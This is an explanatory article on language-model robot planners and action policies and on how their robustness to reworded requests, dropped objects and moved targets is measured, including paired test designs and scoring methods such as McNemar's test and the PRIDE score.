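# Robustness of language-model robot planners to changed requests, failed steps and shifted environments

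## How language models plan for robots

A language-model robot planner turns a person's request into a sequence of steps for a robot. The planner is a large language model or a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. These models suit the job because they have a lot of everyday knowledge that nobody has to program in, such as that a banana is a fruit and a soup can is not, or that making a salad starts with getting the lettuce out of the fridge. Most of them output text, which can't move a robot by itself, so engineers usually pair the planner with an action policy, the trained model or controller that turns one step into robot motion.

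A robot of this kind is robust if it still does the right thing when the request is worded in an unfamiliar way, a grasp fails, or an object is not where it should be. If it does the wrong thing, the fault may be in the planner, the action policy, or whatever passes information between them, and these faults can look the same to someone watching the robot.

### From the request to a list of steps

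In *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications*, Wang, Karnik and colleagues (2025) set a robot arm a task almost identical to "put the fruit on the plate and everything else in the basket", using household objects on a table. Their prompt gave the planner a description of the task and its rules, the current location of every object, two images of the scene, and the skills it could use. A skill is a short behaviour that the planner can call by name, and the only two here were "pick" and "place". The researchers supplied the locations as numbers because the models they tested (GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick) could not determine positions well enough from the images alone.

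The planner first writes out its reasoning and then a full plan. If the table holds a banana, an apple and a can of soup, the plan might look like this, in a simplified form of the notation that Wang and colleagues use and with made-up coordinates:

```
pick(banana)
place(banana, x=0.51, y=0.02)
pick(apple)
place(apple, x=0.58, y=0.05)
pick(soup_can)
place(soup_can, x=0.30, y=-0.25)
```

By this point the planner can have made a logical mistake, such as putting the soup on the plate, or a geometric one, such as setting the banana down in the middle of the plate, where it leaves no room for the apple. A small script then extracts the steps from the model's reply. If the script could not read a reply, Wang and colleagues counted it as a failure.

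In their system, conventional motion-planning software serves as the action policy. For each step, it computes a path for the arm's joints and rejects any path that would make the arm hit something. Many newer robots use a trained model instead. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is an action policy built on a vision-language model, and it maps camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the banana" to motion. The news site Understanding AI dates the approach to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2. A world-action model (WAM) is an action policy built on a model that predicts how the scene will change. One example in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) is DreamZero, which generates video of the next few seconds together with the actions.

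A planner can pass its steps on as words or as numbers. Hi Robot, a 2025 system, passes short written subgoals to a vision-language-action model (VLA). In Helix, which Figure AI presented the same year, a slow vision-language model passes a list of numbers to a policy that runs 200 times a second. An engineer can read Hi Robot's subgoals to check whether the planner asked for the wrong thing, but that check is much harder with Helix.

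### What comes back, and how often

Once a robot starts to move, the quality of its plan depends on the feedback the planner receives. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built at Google that turned several kinds of feedback into text and added it to the planner's prompt as the robot worked. After each skill, a success detector output yes or no to indicate whether the step had achieved its purpose. An object recogniser listed the objects in view, whether or not the planner had requested the list. The planner could also generate questions for a person to answer, such as which drink the user would like.

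Whether any of this matters depends on when the planner uses it. An open-loop planner writes one plan at the start and never revises it. A closed-loop planner replans at least once during the task, using new information about the robot and its surroundings. Wang and colleagues define the control horizon as the number of planned steps the robot carries out before the planner makes a new plan. With a control horizon of two, the planner in the example would replan after the banana was on the plate. With a control horizon of six, it would replan only at the end, unless a step failed outright. They found that most published systems replan either after every step or only when something fails, and that their developers rarely justify the choice.

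Wang and colleagues also gave their closed-loop planner its previous plan and a note of which steps had succeeded, which they call warm-starting. Without it, the model generates each new plan with no record of the previous one.

The action policy runs its own, much faster loop. Many policies produce an action chunk, a batch of motor commands that the robot carries out before it queries the policy again. If a chunk holds 50 commands and the robot executes 50 a second, the robot acts for a full second on an old observation. A robot with a closed-loop planner can therefore still miss something that happens during a movement. A robot can also adjust its arm movements quickly while following a plan that no longer makes sense.

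### Three ways to divide the work

The example so far follows the design in which a planner calls skills. Its best-known early version is SayCan, a Google system from 2022. SayCan had a library of trained skills, each with a short text label, and it had to choose one at a time. It gave each skill *k* the score

p(label *k* | request) × V*k*(current state)

where the first factor is the probability that the language model gives to the label as the next step, and the second is a learned estimate of how well the skill would go from where the robot now stands. Say the language model gives "pick up the banana" 0.5 and "pick up the apple" 0.3, but the banana is out of reach and its second factor is only 0.1, against 0.8 for the apple. The scores are 0.05 and 0.24, and the robot goes for the apple. The language model contributes what would be sensible and the skills contribute what is possible.

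SayCan chose its next action after each step, but as Huang and colleagues point out, it assumed that every earlier step had worked. If the robot dropped an apple, SayCan still treated that step as finished. Two other 2022 papers added the missing feedback. ReAct had a language model alternate between written reasoning and actions, so that each result could inform the reasoning that followed. Inner Monologue added success and failure reports from a physical robot to the same kind of running text, which raised completion rates in both simulated and real trials.

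A second design has the language model write a program. For the fruit request, the program could loop over the objects on the table, putting each fruit on the plate and everything else in the basket. The same loop works for three objects or thirty, unlike a fixed list of steps. Code as Policies and ProgPrompt were early examples, and ProgPrompt also sent error messages from the running program back to the model so that it could repair the code. Dropping a banana does not cause a programming error, however, so the program runs to the end unless it includes a check that the gripper is holding something. The Decoder describes a recent system of this type that generates nine candidate programs at once, either from a single model or from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 together, and has a supervising agent combine them into one.

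In a variant of this design, the language model translates the request into a formal goal, often in the planning language PDDL, instead of writing the steps. The goal might be to have the banana and apple on the plate and the soup can in the basket. A classical solver, which is a search program with no language model in it, then finds a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. LLM+P (2023) works this way. The solver will not skip a step or put steps in an impossible order, provided that the description of the scene is right. But it cannot detect a bad translation. If the model classes a tomato as "everything else" and the user disagrees, the solver will return a valid plan that puts the tomato in the wrong place.

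The third design uses one model for both jobs. A VLA writes a reasoning chain, which is text about the scene and the task, and then produces the motion. For the fruit request, the model might write that the apple is already on the plate, that the banana is next and lies to the left of the gripper, and that the arm should therefore move left and down. Embodied chain-of-thought, published in 2024, named this practice and gave it a fixed structure. Google DeepMind (2025) built a version into Gemini Robotics 1.5, a VLA that "thinks before taking action and shows its process". Wang and colleagues credit embodied chain-of-thought with substantial performance gains, but whether it also helps when something goes wrong is a separate question. An observer can read the chain, but the same model produces both the chain and the motion, so there is no separate planner to detect a mismatch between them.

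### A new request, a slipped banana and a moved plate

Suppose the user says "fruit goes on the plate, the rest can go in the basket". In a system with a separate planner, only the planner reads this sentence. If it writes the same six steps as before, the action policy still receives "pick up the banana" and is unaffected by the new wording. A VLA that takes the user's sentence directly has to handle the new wording itself. Planners have trouble with wording too, and Google's *Gemini Robotics ER* developer documentation advises users to try a common synonym if a term is not working.

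A request that changes partway through a task is harder to handle. For example, the user might say "actually, put the banana in the basket" while the arm is carrying the banana to the plate. The planner has to take in the new request while a step is still running. If it receives input only between steps, it won't get the request until the banana is on the plate. It then has to work out which parts of the old plan still hold. Something must also interrupt the skill in progress, and the action policy has to start its next movement from mid-air with a banana in the gripper, a position that may be rare in its training data. Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, built explicit checks for outside events into their system and let an operator redirect a task under way. They still found instruction-following errors and high sensitivity to prompt wording.

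If the banana slips from the gripper, the action policy has the first chance to correct the error. A VLA that detects the banana back on the table at its next query may grasp it again without involving the planner. If the policy instead continues with an empty gripper, the robot will recover the banana only if the success detector reports the failure and the planner puts "pick up the banana" back into the plan.

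In Google's *Task orchestration*, a tutorial for developers, a planner receives one photograph and a request to put a blue block in an orange bowl. It calls functions that move an imaginary arm and open or close its gripper, and the code returns "success" after every call. The planner gets no second photograph. In the sample run, the model makes nine calls and then reports the task complete. This is reasonable for a demonstration with no robot attached, but a developer who connected a real arm and kept that line of code would get the same report even if the block were still on the table. The planner is formally in a closed loop, since it receives results and could change course, but those results are the same whether or not a step succeeds.

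The third disturbance is the moved plate, and its effect depends on how the planner phrased the step. If the step is "Place the banana at x=0.51, y=0.02" and someone pushes the plate aside, the arm can carry out the step perfectly and still set the banana on the bare table. A planner that replans only after failures will not check the scene again, because no step has failed. "Put the banana on the plate" leaves the position to the action policy, and a VLA with a camera can follow the plate. If someone has removed the plate, better arm control won't help, and the planner has to choose a substitute or ask the user. Wang and colleagues deliberately excluded this complication from their experiments, in which only the robot moved objects on the tables.

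When a failed run ends with the banana on the table, the planner may have left out a step, the action policy may have dropped the banana, the success detector may have counted a failed grasp as a success, or the coordinates may have been out of date. A test that records only whether the task succeeded does not show which of these errors occurred.

### Planners in use in late 2026

Google sells the two halves of the system as separate models. The planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning"), was released on 30 July 2026 and is still listed as the latest version in Google's developer documentation. According to the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), it builds on the general model Gemini 3.5 Flash, takes in text, images, video and audio, and outputs only text. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, write that the model plans the steps,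 hands the motion to any VLA or other tool the developer has connected, and monitors a continuous video feed so that it can retry a failed step without restarting the whole task. In the model card, Google tells users not to rely on it for safety-critical work. Google's newest action policy is a different model with a similar name, Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026) announced on 10 November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*.

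Boston Dynamics has connected its four-legged robot Spot to Gemini Robotics using a design much like SayCan's. The model gets a finite set of tools, each a small script that turns the model's output into a command Spot already accepts.

General-purpose models are starting to do the same work, some without a separate action policy. In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), the MIT researcher Phillip Isola thinks the limits on language models' speed and spatial reasoning are "starting to melt away". Those limits had led to the view that the models might handle high-level planning but could not fully control a robot. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic gave several language models control of simulated and real robots at levels ranging from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions. Google also promotes its general model Gemini 4 Argon for robot control,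 and Rao (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, reports a score of 87% on ERQA, a test of reasoning about physical scenes. By November, *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) could cite several studies in which general models such as GPT-6 Astra outperformed specialised VLAs and WAMs by sending numerical movement commands themselves.

Giving one model both jobs does not remove the delay between looking and acting. In the experiments of *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), GPT-6, Claude Opus and Gemini had to estimate the positions of objects from raw camera images. Wang and colleagues had found that the models of 2025 could not do this. Each model gave a target position for the gripper, software turned that into a series of small commands, and the model received new images only after the series had finished. If a banana slipped halfway through, the model would not see it until then.

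Other teams keep planning and execution separate and use a general model only for planning. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) mentions a system in which GPT-6 Astra plans the subtasks, a VLA carries them out and a trained monitor judges when each is complete. The paper also warns against reading too much into comparisons between such systems, because they differ in several ways at once, so a higher score may come from the model, how much of the task's history it is given, or the interface through which it moves the robot.

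## How robustness is tested and scored

A robustness test measures how far a robot's success rate falls below its baseline after a change. The baseline is the share of tasks the robot completes when nothing disturbs it. For example, a robot might complete 60% of its tasks after someone moves a plate. That result is good or bad depending on how many tasks it completes when the plate stays put.

### A baseline and one controlled change

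The test needs pairs of runs that differ only in the change under study. For the fruit-sorting robot, both runs would start with the same request, the banana, apple and soup can in the same places, and the same seed, a number that fixes the software's random choices. If the apple started nearer the edge of the table in the second run, its position could cause a failure there, rather than the moved plate.

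Simulators allow close matching because a program can put every object back exactly where it was. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen action policies on 8,000 pairs of simulated runs. The first run in each pair has no change. The second repeats the first run's motor commands until the gripper comes close to its target. Then the target moves, the camera shifts, or one of six other changes occurs, and the policy takes control again. The two runs are identical up to that moment, so a difference in outcome should come from the change.

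This reasoning holds only if the simulator gives the same result when a run is repeated unchanged. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) tested this with 293 repeats. Of these, 283 matched the original run exactly, and 290 had the same outcome on every instruction. In a simulator like this one, a drop of about one percentage point would be hard to tell from noise.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as success, and how they will analyse the results, before they see any. A banana that lands on the rim of the plate counts as a success only under a lenient rule, and someone who chooses the rule afterwards can choose the one that suits them. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) wrote down their main comparison, statistical test and expected effect size before they ran the decisive condition. The result fell well outside the predicted range, and they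 reported the prediction as falsified.

Test results can be misleading if developers tune a system on the same layouts they later use to score it. *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) avoids this by refining its system on saved starting states 10 to 24 of each task and reporting results on states 25 to 39.

### Changes before the task and during it

A static shift is a change made before the task starts, and a runtime shift is one made while the robot is working. Suppose a robot is asked to put a banana on a plate. If someone moves the plate before the request, the planner's first image already shows the new position. If someone moves it while the arm is carrying the banana, the plan and any queued motor commands are based on the old position, though having already done part of the task may help the robot. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested matched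 pairs of static and runtime shifts and found that results for one kind are a poor predictor of results for the other.

Comparing a runtime shift with an undisturbed run mixes two things, the difficulty of the changed scene and the effect of meeting the change midway. Pakdamansavoji separated them with a third run. The tests use CALVIN, a simulation in which a robot receives five instructions in a row. In the "Base" run nothing changes. In "Pre" the change is already there when the affected instruction begins, and in "Mid" the same change arrives while the robot is moving. The total loss then splits exactly:

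Mid − Base = (Pre − Base) + (Mid − Pre)

The first bracket measures the effect of the changed scene and the second the effect of timing. In the camera-shift test, a VLA called X-VLA succeeded in 82.8% of cases in Base, 49.4% in Pre and 63.8% in Mid. The total loss of 19.0 points is therefore the 33.4 points lost to the new camera view, minus the 14.4 points regained because the shift came late.

Across the ten policies tested, changes to what the robot sees lowered scores by 5.4 points less when they arrived mid-motion than when they were present from the start. For changes to the objects' positions, the robot's path or the robot itself, timing had no detectable effect. When Pakdamansavoji returned the arm and the policy's memory to the start of the instruction but left the scene changed, the advantage of a late visual change disappeared for every policy. That advantage seems to come from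 progress the robot had already made. Testing only with mid-motion changes could therefore make a policy look better at handling a bad camera view than it is.

These are all action policies that follow one short instruction at a time. The result may not apply to a planner, since one change can make several remaining steps in its plan outdated.

### Three ways to measure the loss

Imagine that two planners each attempt the same 100 tasks, once undisturbed and once after a change. The numbers here are invented.

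| | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved at baseline | 80 | 40 |
| Tasks solved after the change | 64 | 30 |
| Tasks solved both times | 56 | 30 |
| Absolute drop | 16 points | 10 points |
| Relative drop | 20% | 25% |
| Share of baseline successes kept | 70% | 75% |

The absolute drop is the baseline success rate minus the success rate after the change. By this measure planner B is more robust, with a drop of 10 points compared with 16 for planner A. The relative drop divides that loss by the baseline, which makes planner A more robust because it lost 20% of its baseline (16 of 80) while planner B lost 25% (10 of 40).

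Planner B is ahead again in the last row, which considers only the tasks that each planner solved at baseline. Planner A failed 24 tasks that it had solved before, but it also solved 8 that it had failed, perhaps because the plate had moved somewhere easier to reach. In the two rows above, those 8 gains offset a third of its losses. Planner A is the more useful after the change, solving 64 tasks to planner B's 30, but none of the three measures shows this.

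Real results can reverse in the same way. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, SmolVLA's success rate dropped by 11.0 points, the smallest drop among the fourteen policies. But SmolVLA had solved only 26.1% of the cases without the change, and it failed 56.1% of those with the change. MolmoAct2 dropped 13.4 points from a baseline of 80.3%, but it failed only 20.8% of the cases it had solved without the change. It solved 5,091 cases both with and without the change, 1,336 only without it and 264 only with it.

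A weak policy can also score well on robustness because its success rate has little room to fall. In one group of cases with altered object positions, SmolVLA's baseline was 0.4%, so no change could have lowered it by more than 0.4 percentage points. A drop means little without the baseline, and the paired counts are more informative still.

### Alpha, a test of a language planner

In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) applied a paired design to a language planner and compared that planner with a scripted one that contains no language model. If a block slips and both planners fail, the language model probably did not cause the failure.

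The task is to pick up a red block with a simulated arm and put it down in a marked zone. The language planner, an openly available model called Llama-3, receives the blocks' positions as numbers and writes a plan in JSON, a strict text format for data. The steps are to move above the block, move down to it, grip, lift, move to the zone and release. A validator checks the plan's format before the arm moves. The scripted planner uses fixed rules to work out equivalent steps and sends them directly to the controller, without writing any text.

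Each planner made 75 runs with matching seeds and starting positions. Ten of these runs had no fault. Joy injected four kinds of fault, each at three strengths with five runs per strength, and added five runs that combined two of the faults.

| Condition | Runs per planner | Scripted planner succeeded | Llama-3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Outdated observation | 15 | 15 | 15 |
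| Slipping grip | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Targets shifted out of reach | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Outdated observation and slipping grip | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Corrupted planner output | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 75 | 48 | 33 |

The totals are 64% for the scripted planner and 44% for Llama-3. Each is an estimate from a limited number of runs, so Joy gives a 95% confidence interval, a range from a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. For a success share *p* in *n* runs, the Wilson version of the interval is

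(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

The interval is 53% to 74% for the scripted planner and 33% to 55% for Llama-3. With only five runs, the interval is too wide to be of much use. Three successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate from 23% to 88%.

The slight overlap between the two overall intervals doesn't show that the planners perform equally, because the intervals are calculated without using the pairing. McNemar's test does use it, by counting only discordant pairs, in which one planner succeeded and the other failed. Both planners succeeded in 33 pairs and both failed in 27. In the other 15, only the scripted planner succeeded.

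If the planners were equally good, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss. Write *b* for the pairs that went one way, *c* for those that went the other, and *n* for their sum. Fair tosses would give an average of *n*/2 for *b*, with a variance of *n*/4. The squared distance from the average, divided by the variance, is

(*b* − *n*/2)² / (*n*/4) = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

Statisticians usually subtract 1 from the difference before squaring, because counts change in whole steps. With *b* = 15 and *c* = 0, this gives (15 − 1)² / 15 = 196/15 = 13.07. Equally good planners would produce a value at least this large about three times in 10,000.

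All 15 discordant pairs come from the runs with corrupted planner output. In the remaining runs, each planner succeeded in 33 of 60. Joy concludes that the language planner has "zero intrinsic reasoning deficit" under physical, kinematic or perceptual disturbances.

### Does equal success mean equal reasoning?

Joy says the corrupted runs test the format and not the model's reasoning, and is right to set them aside. The fault deletes parts of the plan's text or breaks its syntax, but the scripted planner writes no text, so it was unaffected. The 15 to 0 result therefore compares a planner with damaged output to one with intact output. A scripted planner that had to send its plan through the same JSON might well have failed just as often.

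Joy's formula puts the chance of corruption at about 46% at low strength, 73% at medium and 100% at high, yet all 15 Llama-3 runs failed. If each run had its own independent draw, the chance of corruption in all ten low- and medium-strength runs would be less than 1 in 200. Either corruption occurred more often than the formula implies or some intact plans failed too.

In the other 60 pairs, the planner's reasoning could make little difference. In 25 of them there was no fault or a harmless one. The outdated observation put the block 2.5 cm too high, which the gripper could tolerate, and the delay was half a second at all three nominal strengths. These runs do show that Llama-3 can write the basic plan. In another 15, the software shifted the arm's targets after the planner had chosen them, and neither planner ever succeeded. In the remaining 20, a random draw decided whether the grip slipped,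 and the shared seed made the draw the same for both planners. In the 15 runs with this fault alone, the block reached the zone in exactly the runs where the grip held.

Llama-3 also could not replan. It received one observation of the scene and wrote one plan, which the arm carried out in open loop. If the block fell, the planner received no report or new observation, and Joy leaves picking up a dropped block to future work. If the validator rejected a plan, the run ended without a request for another. The equal scores after a slip therefore don't show whether Llama-3 could have worked out what to do next.

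Planners with equal success rates can also behave differently. When Joy shifted the targets by a medium amount, the block ended up 22 cm from the centre of the zone with the scripted planner and 32 cm away with Llama-3. With low and medium shifts, only the Llama-3 runs set off the safety monitor. The success rule counted all of these runs as failures.

That rule is unclear. The task description gives the zone a radius of 5 cm, with a "bounding threshold" of 8 cm, while the safety monitor's specification gives 18 cm. At low strength, the final errors were 17.94 cm for the scripted planner and 18.39 cm for Llama-3. The published scores fit the tighter rule, under which both planners failed. Under the 18 cm rule, the scripted planner would have succeeded in all five of these runs and Llama-3 in none, raising the number of discordant pairs from zero to five.

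Joy reports that the five runs at each strength of this fault gave identical errors, because the block positions, the model's output and the simulated physics did not vary, so the five runs amount to one observation. Trinh and colleagues, whose simulator is also deterministic, treated their ten tasks as ten observations, although they had run 600 episodes in each condition. The 60 pairs in Alpha likewise provide much less evidence than 60 independent observations would, and they all come from one task and one model.

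The scripted planner is still a useful addition because it also failed in 27 of the 42 cases where Llama-3 failed. Without this comparison, a reader might have blamed the language model for all 42 failures.

### When the scene gives the task away

Alpha never varies the request, which always amounts to a block and a zone. A test of how a robot handles reworded or changed requests must vary them, and it must also use tasks where the robot needs the words to know what to do. Otherwise, the robot can ignore the request. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that a policy that had learned to pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket still went for the dressing, with nearly the same movements, when a string of random letters replaced the instruction.

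LIBERO, the benchmark behind this example, is a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. *LIBERO-MAX* and *LIBERO-Pro2.0* both build on it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (*LIBERO*, 2023) designed it to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next, and they supplied 50 human demonstrations of each task. Every task has a formal goal. For "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the goal is met, and the simulator ends the run, once the drawer is open and the bowl is inside.

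Robustness studies mostly use four suites of ten tasks. Trinh and colleagues examined the task files to determine what information the instruction must provide in each.

| Suite | Scenes | Tasks | What language must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 1 | Put a black bowl on the plate | Which of two identical bowls |
| LIBERO-Object | 10 | Put one grocery item in the basket | Which item |
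| LIBERO-Goal | 1 | Ten different goals, such as turning on the stove | The goal itself |
| LIBERO-Long | 9 | Ten different goals, mostly in two parts | Little, since the scene nearly always fixes the task |

LIBERO-Goal is the only suite in which the text alone determines the goal. All ten tasks start from the same scene and can be done in it, so the robot can't tell from the camera image whether to turn on the stove or put the wine bottle on the rack. In LIBERO-Object, the instruction names the item, but each scene is used for only one task. A policy can learn to associate a certain arrangement of groceries with alphabet soup and fetch the soup without using the instruction. The arrangement of objects also differs between tasks in LIBERO-Spatial, and eight of the nine scenes in LIBERO-Long have only one task.

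The original LIBERO paper contains an early sign of this problem. Liu and colleagues trained policies for LIBERO-Long with labels such as "Task 5" instead of task descriptions and found no statistically significant difference in performance. The policies needed some way to tell the tasks apart, but they gained no measurable advantage from the meaning of the words.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, tested the effect of layout directly. They kept the starting state fixed, swapped in the instruction of another task that was possible in the same scene, and checked every task's goal to see which one the robot had completed. In LIBERO-Goal, the VLA OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new instruction 97% of the time. In LIBERO-Object, it did so 0 to 1% of the time and nearly always completed the scene's usual task instead. It still succeeded 97 to 100% of the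 time in that suite when the instruction was gibberish, so a rewording test there would have given it an almost perfect score for robustness to wording.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) concluded that several VLAs seemed to cope well with rewritten instructions because they ignored the instructions. OpenVLA-OFT's success in LIBERO-Object hardly changed when the researchers left the instruction blank, but fell almost to zero when they asked for a different object in the same scene.

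The table above shows where a policy could work out the task from the scene alone. The policy may still use the instruction in those cases, and only an experiment can show whether it does. Xie and Alanwar also tested π0.5, another VLA. With swapped instructions in LIBERO-Object, it completed the requested task 28% of the time, the scene's usual task 30% of the time, and neither in the remaining 42%. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did much worse in LIBERO-Long without an instruction, although a policy could work out nearly all of those tasks from the scene.

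Other tests show the same contrast between LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Goal, but its size varies a lot. In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the policy π0 received a generic command such as "do something" for every task and still succeeded 43.4% of the time in LIBERO-Object, against 2.2% in LIBERO-Goal. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that π0.5 with a null prompt fell from baselines above 90% to 31.6% in LIBERO-Object and 5.8% in LIBERO-Goal. Xie and Alanwar gave π0.5 unreadable instructions in LIBERO-Object and measured 62 to 72%, about twice the null-prompt score. The scores evidently depend on the version of the model and on how researchers remove the language, so a figure from one study can't simply serve as the baseline for another.

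Even on LIBERO-Goal, a model can score some points without understanding the instruction. When the instruction was gibberish or empty, OpenVLA-OFT performed a default task, such as turning on the stove. It still scored 10 to 13% because the default was sometimes the task being scored.

Most of these experiments concern VLAs, but a test of a separate planner can have the same flaw. Suppose every table in the test holds fruit, a plate and a basket, and the correct plan always puts the fruit on the plate. A planner could then ignore the request, infer the plan from the objects alone, and still pass every rewording. It would fail if the test also included "put the fruit in the basket" for the same tables.

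## When the same request is worded differently

In a robot with a separate planner, wording matters both in the user's request to the planner and in the steps the planner sends to the action policy. The planner can keep an unusual request from reaching the action policy, but its own phrasing may also change what the arm does, for example if it writes "grab the banana" instead of "pick up the banana". A VLA that takes the user's sentence directly has no planner to rephrase it, and rewording affects action policies much more than it affects planners.

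### Rewording the request to the planner

Large language models handle rewording fairly well when they only have to produce a plan. In *ALRM*, Gaboardi dos Santos, Khadraoui and colleagues (2026) tested ten of them as planners for a simulated robot arm. They describe a benchmark of 56 tasks, but three scenes with three jobs each and six wordings per job make 54. The table shows the wordings of one job, with the average scores of the four large models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1) across all the jobs.

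| Type of wording | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain command | "Pick up the lemon and peach and place them in the trash" | 88.8% |
| Synonyms | "Grab the lemon and peach and throw them in the garbage" | 92.3% |
| Different sentence structure | The plain command as a question, starting "Can you" | 84.0% |
| Casual talk | "toss the lemon and peach in the bin", after a remark that the fruit is rotten | 84.7% |
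| Inference needed (two wordings per job) | A request for "the sourest and the biggest fruits" | 84.3% |

Using synonyms did not lower scores. The other changes lowered them by four or five percentage points, though even that loss is uncertain. Three other language models gave each plan 2 marks for a full solution, 1 for a partial solution and 0 for a failure, and each percentage is the share of available marks earned. Changing the sentence structure lost seven marks out of 144. Because partial solutions earn marks, the percentages can also overstate how many tasks a model fully solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73.1% in one mode but fully solved only 25 of the 54 tasks.

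The system's design helps explain why synonyms are harmless. The planner can request a list of the objects in the scene, and it gets an error message if it uses a name not on the list. It also writes each step using the template "Pick up [object name] and place it", followed by a destination. The planner therefore changes "garbage" in a request to "trash" before the robot moves anything.

This test did not use an action policy. The simulation returned placeholder positions and counted any correctly formatted movement as a success, so the scores measure only the plan. The six small models did much worse. When they wrote code to control the arm, they averaged 54.6% on plain commands and 45.8% on requests that needed inference. They failed mostly for reasons other than wording. Mistral-7B, for example, often wrote a whole plan when it was supposed to give one action at a time.

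### Rewording the instruction to the action policy

*Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (Karnik, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence that rewording an instruction can make an action policy fail. The researchers gave GPT-4o a picture of the scene and a bare task name, asked it for difficult instructions, tried these on a robot policy, and fed the failures back as examples for the next round. The policy, 3D-Diffuser, could follow "Open the drawer" but not "Grip the handle gently and pull it towards yourself". Its success rate fell from 90% to 53% on the simulated benchmark CALVIN, and from 79% to 3% on another, RLBench, even though the researchers did not use the feedback rounds there. They suspected that the drop was larger on RLBench because its training instructions came from templates, while people had written CALVIN's.

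A search for failures will find more of them than an ordinary user would. Even when GPT-4o simply rephrased the CALVIN instructions, though, 3D-Diffuser's success rate dropped by a large amount, to 66.9%.

Newer policies built on large vision-language models have the same weakness. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that the VLA π0.5 turned on a simulated stove in 100% of runs when told to "switch on the stove" and in 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered success by 56 points for π0.5 and by 19 points for its predecessor, π0. Some other effects have little to do with meaning. Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised success by 44 points. Calling an eggplant purple raised it by 61 points in one task and lowered it by 30 in another. In one comparison, "fire up the stove" worked every time and "turn on the stove" worked 6% of the time.

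These are extremes, because Watts and Cui searched for pairs of phrases that differed by one edit and gave very different results. They tested 426 candidate pairs for π0.5 without correcting for the number of comparisons, so they expected about 21 to look significant by chance. They also excluded eight of the 23 sets of phrases that passed the test for π0.5, because the less successful phrase could have referred to another object in the scene. But among tasks included in π0.5's fine-tuning (its final training, on the benchmark's own demonstrations), 44% of the pairs differed significantly and by at least 18 points, which is more than chance can explain.

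The researchers then searched for the best wording of each task. A model proposed 16 phrasings, the researchers scored them on the robot, and the model used the scores to propose more, for three rounds. π0 had done 21 points worse on tasks whose object names were missing from its training text, but with the best wordings the gap shrank to 3 points. Much of its apparent difficulty with new objects therefore came from their names. However, a user cannot know the best wording in advance.

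### Object names, indirect requests and the PRIDE score

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) built *LIBERO-Para* to test which kinds of rewording reduce performance most. They started from LIBERO-Goal, the suite in which only the text identifies the task, and changed nothing but the instructions. They reworded the action in ten ways and the object in three, separately and together, which gives 43 types of rewording. The full test has 4,092 instructions, about 100 of each type.

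Success rates dropped sharply for all seven VLA configurations when instructions were reworded. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 fell least, from 98.8% to 76.0%, and VLA-Adapter fell most, from 98.2% to 46.3%. Renaming the object caused most of the drop. Success rates were 20 to 51 points lower when an instruction used a new name for the object, such as "cooktop" for "stove", than when it kept the original name. Kim and colleagues note that training data often uses a single name for each object. Changing the verb matters less because most objects allow only a few actions, and a robot that has identified the stove can do little except turn it on.

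Indirect requests also lowered success, from an average of 82.7% with the action wording unchanged to about 48% for questions and hints. Some of these failures are debatable. "Is the stove heating up?" may be a request to turn the stove on or just a question, so a robot that leaves it alone has not clearly done the wrong thing. Failures are not debatable in this way when the request is direct and only the name of the stove has changed.

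A plain success rate treats all paraphrases alike, so the benchmark adds a score called PRIDE, which gives more credit for success on wordings further from the original. It combines two similarities. For the keywords, a program takes each content word in the original, finds the closest word in the paraphrase by comparing numerical representations of their meanings, and averages the results. For the structure, it draws both sentences as grammar trees, counts the edits needed to turn one tree into the other, divides by the total number of nodes, and subtracts the result from 1. Then

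distance = 1 − (α × keyword similarity + (1 − α) × structural similarity)

with α normally set to 0.5, and

PRIDE = 100 × (sum of distances over successful runs) / (sum of distances over all runs)

Suppose a policy gets two paraphrases of an instruction, at distances of 0.1 and 0.4 from the original wording, and succeeds only on the closer one. Its success rate is 50%, but its PRIDE score, which weights each success by the paraphrase's distance, is 100 × 0.1/0.5 = 20. VLA-Adapter has a success rate of 46.3% but a PRIDE score of 36.1, because its successes are mostly on the easier paraphrases. The gap is smaller for π0.5, which has a success rate of 71.4% and a PRIDE score of 65.4.

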